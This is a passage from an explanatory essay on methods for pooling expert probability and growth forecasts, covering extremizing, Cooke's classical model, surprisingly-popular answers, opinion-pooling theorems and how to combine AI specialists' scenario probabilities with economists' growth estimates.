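These adjustments are large. With a = 2.43, an average of 70% becomes 89%. The median was more accurate than the linear average before extremizing and less accurate afterwards. The less expert half needed more extremizing, presumably because they had kept their forecasts closer to 50%, and after it they had the best score of all. But the scores after extremizing are too favorable, because Baron and colleagues chose each a after they knew the outcomes.

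*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) also developed a formula with a single adjustable number. It did better than several widely used rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The best multiplier for the log-odds in those data was between about 1.2 and 3.9, which would turn 70% into anything from 73% to 97%. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the multiplier gives the organiser one more number to choose and possibly get wrong. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for an average very similar to the average of log-odds, that moving the result slightly further from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt.

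I would be reluctant to extremize forecasts of growth in 2040, because nobody has a set of resolved forecasts like these for estimating the extremizing factor, a.

Someone guessing in 2011 whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of the year might hold back, assuming that other people had read more about Italian politics. On questions like the one about 2040, forecasters also hold back because much of what would settle them is unknown to everyone, so pooling can't supply it. Baron and colleagues expect questions with more of this irreducible uncertainty to need less extremizing. They have also found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because people had been far too confident.

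### Two specialists with separate evidence

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) studied why pooling improved forecasts in four years of geopolitical tournaments. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by cancelling random errors. This helps when forecasters have the same evidence and differ by accident, but averaging can lose accuracy when they differ because each knows something the others don't.

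Suppose an AI specialist and an economist both start by giving fast growth a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The AI specialist has seen unpublished test results that are six times as likely if fast growth is coming as if it isn't, so her odds rise to 6 to 9, or 40%. The economist has data on firms' use of AI that are three times as likely if fast growth is coming as if it isn't, so his odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%.

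If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply them:

(1/9) × 6 × 3 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1, which is 67%

The linear average is 32.5%, which is lower than the AI specialist's own forecast, even though the economist's evidence should have made the specialist more confident.

Now suppose the economist's data count against fast growth by 3 to 1. His odds fall to 1 to 27, or 3.6%.

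| Economist's evidence | AI specialist | Economist | Linear average | Average of log-odds | All evidence combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 for | 40% | 25% | 32.5% | 32% | 67% |
| 3 to 1 against | 40% | 3.6% | 22% | 14% | 18% |

Averaging two people's forecasts works fairly well when their evidence points in opposite directions, because the right answer is then somewhere between the two. When both people have moved the same way from their starting point, the right answer is further from that point than either forecast.

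A specialist who claims only what her own evidence supports will often give a modest forecast. An organiser who averages several such forecasts may conclude that nothing unusual is likely, even if the specialists' combined evidence strongly suggests otherwise.

Ordinary extremizing would make the first row worse. Both averages are below 50%, so pushing them away from 50% lowers them, and with a = 2 the 32% becomes 18%. The organiser should push away from the 10% starting point instead. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing in this way, and *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise treats the choice of starting point as separate from the size of the push. In log-odds, the rule is:

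pooled log-odds = prior log-odds + a × (average log-odds − prior log-odds)

Here the prior is the probability people gave before they saw their own evidence. When two people have independent evidence, a = 2 gives exactly 67% in the first row and 18% in the second. In general, a should equal the number of people if all their evidence is independent, and 1 if they all have the same evidence.

The starting point also changes the answer for the panel of five. With a = 2, pushing their 15.1% away from 50% gives 3.1%, but pushing it away from a 10% prior gives 22%.

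### When the evidence overlaps or the starting points differ

The 67% is too high if the specialists share some evidence. Suppose both have read a study that favours fast growth by 2 to 1, and it accounts for part of both the AI specialist's 6 to 1 and the economist's 3 to 1. Multiplying 6 by 3 counts the study twice, so the organiser has to divide by 2. The combined evidence is then 9 to 1, and the answer is 50%. If the AI specialist's evidence already includes everything the economist knows, the answer is her 40%.

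Evidence can overlap even when people have read different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Two people each see one flip land heads, and each gives tomorrow's flip a 2/3 probability of landing heads. The combined answer is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips. Multiplying their evidence as if it were independent would give 4/5, which is too high because both flips are informative only through what they reveal about the coin's bias. An AI specialist's test results and an economist's adoption data could overlap in the same way if both mainly reflect how good the latest models are.

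The calculation also depends on the prior, which the organiser can't work out from the final forecasts. The table assumes forecasts of 40% and 25%, based on independent evidence.

| Prior that both people started from | Combined answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 18% |

With a prior of 10%, both people have found evidence for fast growth. With a prior of 50%, both have found evidence against it.

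If the two started from different priors, there may be no single right answer. Suppose the AI specialist started at 30% and the economist at 5%. To reach 40%, the AI specialist must have had evidence of about 1.6 to 1, and to reach 25%, the economist must have had evidence of about 6.3 to 1. Together that is nearly 10 to 1, which would take the AI specialist to 81% and the economist to 34%, so they could share all their evidence and still be 47 points apart.

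An organiser should therefore ask each person for a starting probability, the main evidence that moved them, and how far it moved them. Organisers rarely do this. Satopää and colleagues tested a method that needs a shared prior, but had to assume 50% because the tournament's forecasters had not routinely reported their priors. Someone who has only the final forecasts and doesn't know what evidence they are based on is safer using an ordinary average. A panel that has spent weeks exchanging evidence needs less extremizing than one whose members have never met.

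### Pooling ranges

Forecasters often give a range as well as a best guess. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its respondents for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and pooled their answers in two ways. For its main results, it took the median answer at each percentile. To study disagreement, it fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions.

The second method gives wider ranges because it includes the disagreement between people. For growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, the economists' 90th percentile was 7.0% by the first method and 8.4% by the second. The institute warns that averaging distributions can produce a poorly calibrated forecast even if everyone on the panel is well calibrated. If each person's 80% range contains the truth 80% of the time, a wider range will contain it more than 80% of the time.

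### Cooke's model

All the rules so far treat every respondent alike. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for giving people unequal weights, which he called the classical model. It uses seed questions and has six steps:

1. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question and for every question in the real forecast.
2. The organiser counts how many true answers to the seed questions fall below the expert's 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th. A well-calibrated expert should have about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% in these four intervals.
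3. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have missed those percentages by at least as much, through bad luck alone. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
4. The *information score* measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a very vague forecast that spreads its probability over all the plausible values.
5. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Everyone else's weight is proportional to calibration × information.
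6. The organiser tries different cutoffs, scores each resulting pool as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff that gives the highest combined score. She then uses those weights to average the experts' distributions for the real forecast.

For step 3, let sⱼ be the share of true answers in interval j, pⱼ the expected share, and N the number of seed questions. The organiser calculates

2N × Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ)

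and looks up the probability of a value at least that large in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard statistical table.

Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the four intervals would contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers. The information scores are invented.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
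|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 66% |
| Frank | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 34% |
| Grace | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.0003 | 0% |

Grace gives the narrowest ranges, but half the true answers fall outside them when only a tenth should. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores usually differ much less, so an expert can't make up for very poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

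Scoring the pool on the same seed questions that set the weights makes the method look better than it is. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke used cross-validation on 33 professional studies, setting the weights with 80% of the seed questions, testing them on the rest, and repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights had beaten equal weights in 32 of the studies when the same questions were used to set and test them, and still won in 26 when tested on held-back questions. If the two methods were equally good, a result as lopsided as 26 out of 33 would happen about once in a thousand times.

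Colson and Cooke scored each pool by multiplying its calibration score by its information score. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised could reasonably prefer equal weights.

In 2008, Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, tested Cooke's weights by removing seed questions one at a time and predicting each from the others, and found no clear advantage. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method, because leaving out the question an expert did worst on raises her weight when the pool has to answer that question. The objection is fair, but it also shows how much the weights can depend on one answer. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes more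 generally that complex pooling methods need more data than panels of human experts usually provide, and reports the prevailing view that simple averages tend to do better.

Twenty seed questions can expose someone like Grace, but they are too few to rank Eva above Frank reliably, and a good score may not carry over to forecasts of AI's economic effects. The most defensible way to use Cooke's model here is to publish its result beside the equally weighted one. If the two results are close, the choice between them doesn't matter, but if they are far apart, readers should know which experts caused the difference.

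### Asking people what the others will say

When there are no seed questions or track records, an organiser can still learn something by asking people to predict one another's answers. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to do this in 2017. For example, the organiser asks people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of people will say yes. Many wrongly say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but still expect most others to say yes.

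Suppose 65% of people say yes, but they predicted, on average, that 80% would. "No" got 35% of the votes, more than the 20% they expected, so it is the *surprisingly popular* answer and the organiser chooses it. In tests on subjects such as state capitals and skin lesions, this rule led to about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

*Pivoting*, a method by Asa Palley and Jack Soll, applies a similar idea to numbers. It corrects for evidence that everyone shares, which has too much influence on an average because every answer includes it. Suppose a panel is estimating what share of firms use AI for payroll. Everyone has read a survey that says 30%, and each person also has private knowledge of a few firms, which averages 50% across the panel. If they give the two equal weight, their average answer is 40%. But when they predict the panel's average, they rely more on the survey, because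 it is the only evidence they know the others have. Their average prediction is 35%. The simplest version of pivoting moves the answer away from that prediction by the size of the gap:

average answer + (average answer − average prediction) = 40% + (40% − 35%) = 45%

This moves the answer part of the way towards the 50% that the private evidence suggests.

Both methods depend on people having a reasonable idea of what others think. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. If a panel makes that mistake, worry will be less common than predicted, and the reassuring answer will be surprisingly popular only because the predictions were wrong. Prelec and his colleagues also used questions whose answers some people already knew, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). There may be nobody with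 comparable knowledge of growth in 2040.

Baron and colleagues also suggest asking each respondent how likely she would be to be right if she had all the available information. Her answer would help show how much less extreme she has made her forecast because of what she doesn't know, though they expect such answers to be error-prone. They found that weighting people by their self-rated expertise on each question improved accuracy, so it is worth asking respondents how much they know about each one.

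### How many votes should each field get?

The Forecasting Research Institute's March 2026 survey included 69 economists and 52 AI experts. Economists get 57% of the total weight if every person counts equally, and 50% if each field does. The choice hardly affects the combined estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress, which is about 15% either way, because the two groups' averages were only 2 percentage points apart.

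The pooling method matters more for forecasts of growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress. The economists' median forecast was 3.5% and the AI experts' was 5.3%. The median of everyone together was 4.0%, but the simple average of the two fields' medians is 4.4%. The mix of people on a panel can have a larger effect. Only 23% of the experts who answered the institute's similar LEAP survey were economists. If the March survey's two medians were weighted by that mix, their average would be 4.9%.

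The organiser can't tell from the data which of these is right. The panel has 69 economists because of whom the institute invited and who replied, which doesn't justify giving economists 57% of the influence. But giving each field one vote is also a choice, and the result depends on what counts as a field. If the organiser counts the policy researchers among the AI experts as a separate field from the people in industry, economists get a third of the vote instead of half.

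The best argument for voting by field is that colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n people have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their answers is only as useful as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

people whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.2, the 69 economists are worth 4.7 independent people and the 52 AI experts are worth 4.6, so the two groups deserve almost equal weight. With no correlation at all, they are worth 69 and 52, and counting everyone equally is better. Economists who forecast AI's effects often share methods and reading, as the studies that borrow Acemoglu's method do, so some correlation is likely.

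This argument assumes that both groups are equally competent on the question. If only one has the relevant evidence, the other's answer should get no weight. On a question with several parts, the right weights may differ from part to part. An organiser should publish each group's answer before any combined figure, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

### Choosing a rule

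| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Many respondents, some of them careless | Median |
| Any one of several views could be right, and nobody knows which | Linear average |
| A few careful respondents with good reasons for very high or low answers | Average of log-odds |
| Respondents with separate evidence who started from the same prior | Multiply their evidence, and divide out whatever they share |
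| Many resolved forecasts on similar questions | Average, then extremize by an amount chosen on some of those questions and checked on others |
| Respondents who have read the same sources and discussed them | Average or median, with little or no extremizing |
| Ranges, plus at least ten or twenty good seed questions | Cooke's model, published beside the equally weighted result |
| No track record, but a minority may know something most people don't | Surprisingly popular answer, or pivoting for numbers |
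| Fields of unequal size that disagree | Separate results for each field, then one vote per field if colleagues probably share errors |

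## Joining the parts into one forecast

Giving AI specialists and economists equal weight as groups is reasonable when both know a similar amount about a question. When their knowledge covers different events, an organiser may want to give most of the weight on each event to the group that knows more about it. But varying the weights this way can produce inconsistent probabilities.

### Why not give each field more weight on its own events?

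Suppose the question is again whether US growth will exceed 5% in some year before 2040. Event A is that growth does exceed 5%, and AI is the main reason the first time it happens. Event B is that growth does exceed 5%, but the main reason the first time is something else, such as a rebound from a recession. A and B can't both happen.

| Event | AI specialist | Economist | Weights | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
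| A | 50% | 10% | 80% and 20% | 42% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 20% and 80% | 26% |
| A or B | 60% | 40% | 50% and 50% | 50% |

The organiser trusts the AI specialist more about A and the economist more about B. She sees no reason to prefer either expert on "A or B", which means that growth exceeds 5%.

Since A and B exclude each other, the last figure should be 42% + 26%, or 68%, but it is 50%. Changing the weights in the last row can't fix this, because 68% is higher than either expert's own probability of fast growth. The total can even exceed 100%. If the AI specialist gave A 90% and B 10%, and the economist gave the reverse, the same weights would produce 74% for each event, or 148% in total.

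No cleverer choice of weights avoids the problem in general. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, credit the classic theorem to Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981. It applies to any pooling rule that always gives coherent probabilities and meets three conditions:

- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that people gave that event.
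- If everyone is certain that an event will happen, the pooled probability is 100%.
- The set of events includes everything that "not" and "or" can build from its members, and has more than four members.

Only weighted averages with the same weights for every event meet the conditions. The third condition excludes a single yes-or-no question, which has just four events (yes, no, either and neither). For such a question, other rules, such as averaging log-odds, also meet the remaining conditions.

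To see why the weights have to match, suppose both experts give B no chance. The pooled probability of B must then be zero, so "A or B" must get the same pooled probability as A. This has to hold whatever probabilities the experts give A, so the organiser must use the same rule for A and for "A or B". Swapping A and B shows that B needs the same rule too.

The restriction can disappear if nobody needs probabilities for combinations of events. Dietrich and List give the example of a committee that wants the probability of a blizzard and the probability of an interest-rate increase, but not the probability that at least one of them will happen. Any two probabilities for these events are compatible, so the committee could listen mainly to meteorologists about the blizzard and economists about interest rates. But Dietrich and List also prove that stricter rules about respecting unanimous opinions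 can bring the restriction back, even for unconnected events. Someone forecasting growth has to combine events anyway, because growth could be high for several reasons.

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), Dietrich and List argue that a weighted average can be defended as a procedure, but not as a way to make the most of people's knowledge. An organiser who wants to use each field's knowledge must therefore drop one of the conditions, and the first is the easiest to drop.

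### Probabilities from one field, effects from the other

The organiser can ask AI specialists how likely each scenario is, ask economists what would happen in each, and join the answers with the law of total probability:

P(outcome) = Σ P(scenario) × P(outcome | scenario)

The scenarios must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. The same formula gives average growth when its last term is the growth expected in each scenario.

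Each field has full control over its own part, and the parts can't contradict each other. Any scenario probabilities that add up to 100% are compatible with any forecasts of what would happen in those scenarios. The theorem doesn't apply because the probability of fast growth in the joined forecast depends partly on what AI specialists said about AI, even if none of them said anything about growth.

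The March 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute supplies everything the formula needs. The economists gave slow, moderate and rapid AI progress average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%, so the joined forecast is:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

This matches the economists' median unconditional forecast. Replacing their scenario probabilities with the AI experts' 38.1%, 45.9% and 16.1% raises the result by only about 0.02 percentage points, so the forecast for this period hardly depends on which group judges AI progress.

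For 2045–2049, the economists' median forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.8% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. The AI experts forecast 5.3% with rapid progress. The table shows the effect of replacing 3.5% with 5.3%, first with the economists' probability of rapid progress and then with 50%. In the second row, slow and moderate progress split the other 50% in the same proportion as before.

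| Chance of rapid progress | Joined forecast with 3.5% | Joined forecast with 5.3% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.25 points |
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 0.9 points |

A disagreement about the economic effects of rapid progress matters more to someone who thinks rapid progress is likely. Likewise, a disagreement about how likely it is matters more to someone who expects the effects to be large. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% adds about 0.4 percentage points to expected growth if rapid progress would bring 3.5% growth, and about 1 point if it would bring 5.3%. An organiser with money for one more round of research should do this calculation first, to see which disagreement affects the forecast more.

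The organiser needs to handle missing answers carefully before combining forecasts. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, uses an example that could easily arise with scenarios. One AI specialist gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. Another gives slow progress 20% and moderate progress 60%, but leaves rapid progress blank. Averaging the available answers for each scenario gives 15%, 50% and 50%, which adds up to 115%.

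The second specialist left the box for rapid progress empty, but her other two figures imply 20%. Pettigrew argues that a pooling rule should give the same result whether or not people write down what their other answers imply. Filling in the box gives a pooled forecast of 15%, 50% and 35%, the last being for rapid progress. A method by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi finds the coherent probabilities closest to the figures people wrote down. In its usual form, it would give rapid progress about 43%, only because she left the box empty.

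Experts can also contradict each other even when they answer different questions. If one says there is a 20% chance that progress will be slow or moderate, and another says there is a 30% chance that it will be moderate or rapid, at least one is wrong, because those probabilities must add up to at least 100%. Asking everyone on the AI panel about every scenario prevents both problems.

### What joined medians leave out

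The formula is exact for probabilities and means, but the survey's growth forecasts are medians. The economists' medians happened to combine to a figure close to their unconditional forecast, but the AI experts' did not. For the late 2040s, the AI experts' median forecasts under the three scenarios were 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%. Weighted by their own scenario probabilities, these give 3.7%, while their median unconditional forecast was 3.0%.

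Such gaps arise partly because a median ignores how extreme the less likely outcomes are. Someone who gives 2% growth an 80% chance and 10% growth a 20% chance has a median of 2% but a mean of 3.6%. The group's medians can also come from different people, so the person in the middle for rapid progress may be far from the middle for moderate progress. Some respondents may also have given an overall forecast that didn't fit their other answers. The published medians are not enough to determine how much each of these contributes.

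An organiser planning to join answers should therefore ask each economist for a range of growth forecasts in every scenario and work out the mean of each range. If the AI specialists and the economists are separate panels, she can then average the specialists' probabilities and the economists' mean forecasts for each scenario before joining them. This gives the same result as pairing every AI specialist with every economist and averaging all the joined forecasts.

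She also has to decide whether to forecast the growth rate or the size of the economy. Suppose there is a 10% chance of growing by 18% a year for 25 years and a 90% chance of growing by 2%. Average growth is 3.6% a year, which would make the economy 2.4 times as large. But 18% growth would make it about 63 times as large and 2% growth 1.6 times, so its average size is almost 8 times today's. Neither scenario comes close to that average, so a finance ministry that wants to know what the economy will probably look like should not use it without the scenarios beside it.

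### Panels that work separately

Emergency planners faced a harder version of this problem after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. European governments responded in often conflicting ways, which confused the public. Several institutes then built a shared system called RODOS, in which separate modules covered the release of radioactive material, its spread through the air, and its effects on people, animals and plants. Each module's output became the next one's input.

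Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015) describe this history, in which one of them took part, in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*. They argue against building a single large model for such problems because no one group could vouch for all of it, and it would soon be out of date as each panel of experts revised its own part. They prefer a system that combines a few carefully chosen results from each panel.

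RODOS's builders ended up passing only means from one module to the next, which Smith and colleagues say can be very misleading. It would be just as misleading with AI if growth responded nonlinearly to capability. Suppose the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. If AI does a share *s* of the work at no cost and people move to the rest, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. An AI specialist thinks *s* is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, but reports only the mean, 60%. The economist calculates that output will be 2.5 times as large. Under the specialist's full forecast, output would be either 1.4 or 10 times as large, with a mean of 5.7.

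*Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) points out that the final calculation often needs only a few summaries from each panel, such as a mean and a variance, which panels can supply quickly even when the whole system is huge. In the scenario formula, means are enough because the organiser only multiplies one panel's numbers by the other's. But in the example with *s*, the AI specialist should pass on both possible values and their probabilities.

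According to *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020), separate panels also have to accept each other's conclusions on each other's subjects. They agree in advance which facts are irrelevant to which questions, and what kinds of outcome the user cares about. An economist who thinks the AI panel is far too optimistic must still say what would happen if that panel were right, without changing its probabilities.

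For AI, the agreement about irrelevant facts is the hardest of these to meet. The scenario formula assumes that once an economist knows which scenario has happened, nothing else the AI specialists know would change her growth forecast. That is doubtful for "rapid progress". AI that needs a power station to do a year's office work would affect growth very differently from AI that runs on a laptop, and an AI specialist may know which is more likely. The remedy is to include the system's running cost in the scenario.

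Panels must use the same estimate of anything that affects more than one panel's questions. In a project with Warwickshire County Council on food poverty, Smith and colleagues noticed that the price of oil affects growing food, transporting it and households' ability to reach the shops, which are questions for different panels. If those panels assumed different oil prices, the joined forecast would be inconsistent. Electricity prices and export controls on chips could cause the same problem in a forecast about AI.

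New evidence also complicates the joined forecast. If productivity suddenly jumps, AI may be more capable than the AI specialists thought, or firms may be adopting it faster than the economists thought. If each panel revises its forecast enough to explain the whole jump, the joined forecast counts the jump twice. Panels can safely revise their forecasts alone only when the evidence separates into pieces that each bear on one panel's question. Otherwise, they need to decide together how much of the change each forecast should explain.

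### When the parts don't fit

Slow adoption is easy to count twice. Suppose an AI specialist thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress but writes down 15% because she expects firms to be slow to use the new systems. The economist, who has already allowed for slow adoption, expects growth of 4% with rapid progress and 2% without it. The joined forecast should be 2.6% but comes out at 2.3%. The institute's instruction to judge capability rather than adoption guards against this.

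AI experts and economists may also have different technologies in mind, especially when forecasting the 2040s, long after the survey's scenarios end. Multiplying the AI experts' probability by the economists' growth rate could then combine answers about two different technologies. Forecasters who want a joint forecast for the 2040s should first ask AI specialists for a second set of scenarios that extends that far.

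Shared causes, which affect both AI progress and the economy, are harder to notice. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips. Such a war would rule out rapid progress and also damage the economy directly.

| What happens | Chance | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| War, no rapid progress | 20% | 0.5% |
| Peace, rapid progress | 16% | 3.5% |
| Peace, no rapid progress | 64% | 2.5% |

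An economist who assumes peace and varies only AI progress will forecast 3.5% growth with rapid progress and 2.5% without it. Weighting those forecasts by the probability of each case gives 2.7%, but average growth is 2.3%. Her forecast is too high because she overlooks that war may be the reason rapid progress doesn't arrive. With that possibility included, growth without rapid progress averages 2.0%.

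Someone who wants to know how AI affects growth needs the opposite correction, because only 1 point of the 1.5-point gap between 3.5% and 2.0% comes from AI, and the other 0.5 comes from the war. An organiser who wants a forecast should therefore ask, "What growth would you expect if you learned that AI progress had been rapid?" To estimate AI's effect, she should ask how much growth would change if AI improved faster and everything else stayed the same.

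### When growth pays for better AI

In the forecast so far, AI affects the economy, but the economy affects AI only through a war. In practice, AI companies spend their revenue on computing power, which they use to build better AI. AI can also speed up research, including research on AI. To estimate the probability of rapid progress, an AI specialist therefore has to assume something about revenue, which is part of what the economist is trying to forecast.

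Suppose a 10% improvement in AI earns enough to buy 8% more computing power, and 10% more computing power improves AI by 5%. The first 10% improvement then leads to another 4%, which leads to another 1.6%, and so on. The total is:

10% / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

An economist is better placed to judge the 0.8, and an AI specialist is better placed to judge the 0.5, but neither could work out the 17% alone. If the AI specialist's number were 1.25, the product would be 1 and every round would be as large as the one before. If it were above 1.25, progress would keep accelerating until something outside the calculation stopped it, such as a shortage of electricity.

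Putting dates on the variables turns the loop back into a chain. AI specialists forecast what AI can do in 2028. Economists use that to forecast revenue and investment in 2029, and AI specialists then use the investment forecast to predict what AI can do in 2030. Each field still answers only its own questions, but the number of questions grows quickly. Three scenarios at each of three dates make 27 paths, and few experts will fill in a form that covers them all. Beyond a few steps, the organiser needs a model that includes the loop.

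Jones and Tonetti's growth model has one, but it has little to do with AI in particular. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes how it works. New ideas make workers and machines more productive, which raises output, which pays for more research, which produces more ideas. The rate at which new ideas appear is:

q × R^λ × Q^φ

Here R is research spending, Q is the stock of existing ideas, and q is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional research adds, and φ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to more than forty years of data. According to Coey, the fitted model implies that output will be about 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100.

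The gains come slowly because of "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. The formula 1/(1 − *s*) is an extreme version of this. Even if AI did half of all work for free, output would only double, because people would still need to do the other half.

Coey objects that a model based on the past forty years can't account for what people have learned about AI in the past five. In the model, new ideas help with every task equally, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the weak links. The model also treats ideas about AI like any others, so AI can't specifically speed up its own improvement. Its main constraint is the slow growth of the human workforce, which would matter less if firms could buy digital workers.

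He also doubts that λ and φ will stay the same once AI helps scientists choose experiments and combine earlier findings. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research spending doubles the rate of new ideas. If AI raised λ to 0.75, the same increase in spending would multiply the rate by 2.8. How much AI will change λ is another hybrid question.

Coey objects to what the model leaves out, but he doesn't estimate how much growth the missing factors would add, and he concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. The 4% is best read as a forecast of what happens if AI continues the automation of the past few decades.

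In Epoch's GATE model, investment buys computing power. Computing power and better algorithms together determine how much work AI can do. Automation then raises output, which pays for more investment.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Epoch's GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What the extra output pays for | Research of every kind | Computing power and AI research |
| Decisive inputs from economics | How much weak links hold back output, and how much past research has achieved | How much weak links hold back output, and how much society invests |
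| Decisive inputs from AI specialists | None specific to recent AI | How much computing power it takes to automate more work |

GATE's results depend heavily on the amount of computing power needed to automate most work, which is a guess about machines that don't exist. The economic inputs matter just as much. With fixed proportions, automating 30% of work would raise output by only 43% in total, or 3.6% a year if it takes a decade, whereas GATE's growth can exceed 20% a year at that level of automation. Most of that difference comes from assumptions about investment and weak links, so a better estimate of computing power from an AI specialist would not resolve the difference.

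Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, reviews a wider group of growth models and also concludes that their results depend radically on their assumptions. In one of them, by Tom Davidson, automating AI research leads to explosive growth only under demanding conditions. An organiser could use these models without accepting any single result. She could ask AI specialists for a range for each technical input and economists for a range for each economic one, then run a model with many combinations of these values. The spread of results would show which input most needs better evidence.

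### Who should do the joining?

Combining the forecasts involves tasks such as checking that both fields mean the same thing by each scenario, looking for shared causes, and deciding whether a feedback loop is large enough to matter. These are harder than multiplying the probabilities, which takes a minute on a spreadsheet. Superforecasters, people trained in both fields, and AI forecasting systems could all plausibly do this work.

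The evidence of forecasting skill is strongest for superforecasters, though it comes mostly from short-range questions. AI experts forecast AI progress better than superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament. That is a reason to let AI specialists supply the scenario probabilities, but it is little evidence about who should combine the parts into one forecast.

The March 2026 survey is a more direct test, because the institute removed contradictory answers, which came from people who had joined their own forecasts badly. The table shows the average share removed across ten questions about growth, employment, income and inequality.

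| Group | Average share of answers removed |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 10% |
| Economists | 11% |
| AI experts | 19% |
| General public | 31% |

Superforecasters and economists were about equally consistent, and AI experts made the mistake almost twice as often as either. The expert and superforecaster groups were small, and a consistent forecast can still be wrong. But someone who can't reconcile two of their own answers is a poor choice for combining other people's forecasts. The institute also contacted respondents who gave conflicting answers and let them revise, which an organiser can easily copy.

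People who know both fields are better placed to notice when an economist and an AI specialist use the same phrase differently. Korinek or Cunningham, for example, would probably see at once that "rapid progress" doesn't specify how much cheaper than people the system is. But such people already have their own forecasts, and because few people are qualified for this job, their personal views could have a large influence on the result. An organiser who asked Korinek to join the parts might get a different answer from one who asked an economist who knew as much about AI but shared Acemoglu's expectations.

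AI forecasting systems can repeat the joining thousands of times with different inputs, flag probabilities that don't add up, and compare every expert's reading of a scenario with its written definition. They can also answer hundreds of test questions in the time a person needs for a few, so an organiser can measure their accuracy much faster. She should count only questions whose answers became known after a system's training ended, because it may have seen the answers to earlier ones. As with superforecasters, a good score on those questions would still be weak evidence of accuracy about 2045. Systems trained on much the same text may also share mistakes, and an AI company's system could be biased because it would be forecasting the value of its maker's product.

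Whoever joins the parts into one forecast must be able to explain the result. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that decision-makers reject a system's advice when it comes without reasons, even if the advice is accurate. RODOS therefore listed the consequences of each strategy separately. In one comparison, relocating 706,000 people would prevent an estimated 3,200 fatal cancers at a cost of 28 billion roubles. Relocating 160,000 and protecting the others in different ways would prevent an estimated 1,700 at a cost of 17 billion. Officials could compare the strategies and disagree with the ranking without rejecting the science.

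A sensible arrangement is for someone trained in both fields to write the scenarios and for software to check the answers and run the combinations. A superforecaster who had no part in writing the scenarios can then look for shared causes and give her own overall forecast, which the organiser should publish next to the formula's result. If the formula gives 2.8% and the superforecaster says 3.5%, she should have to say whether she changed a scenario's probability, changed its effect on growth, or added something that neither panel was asked about.
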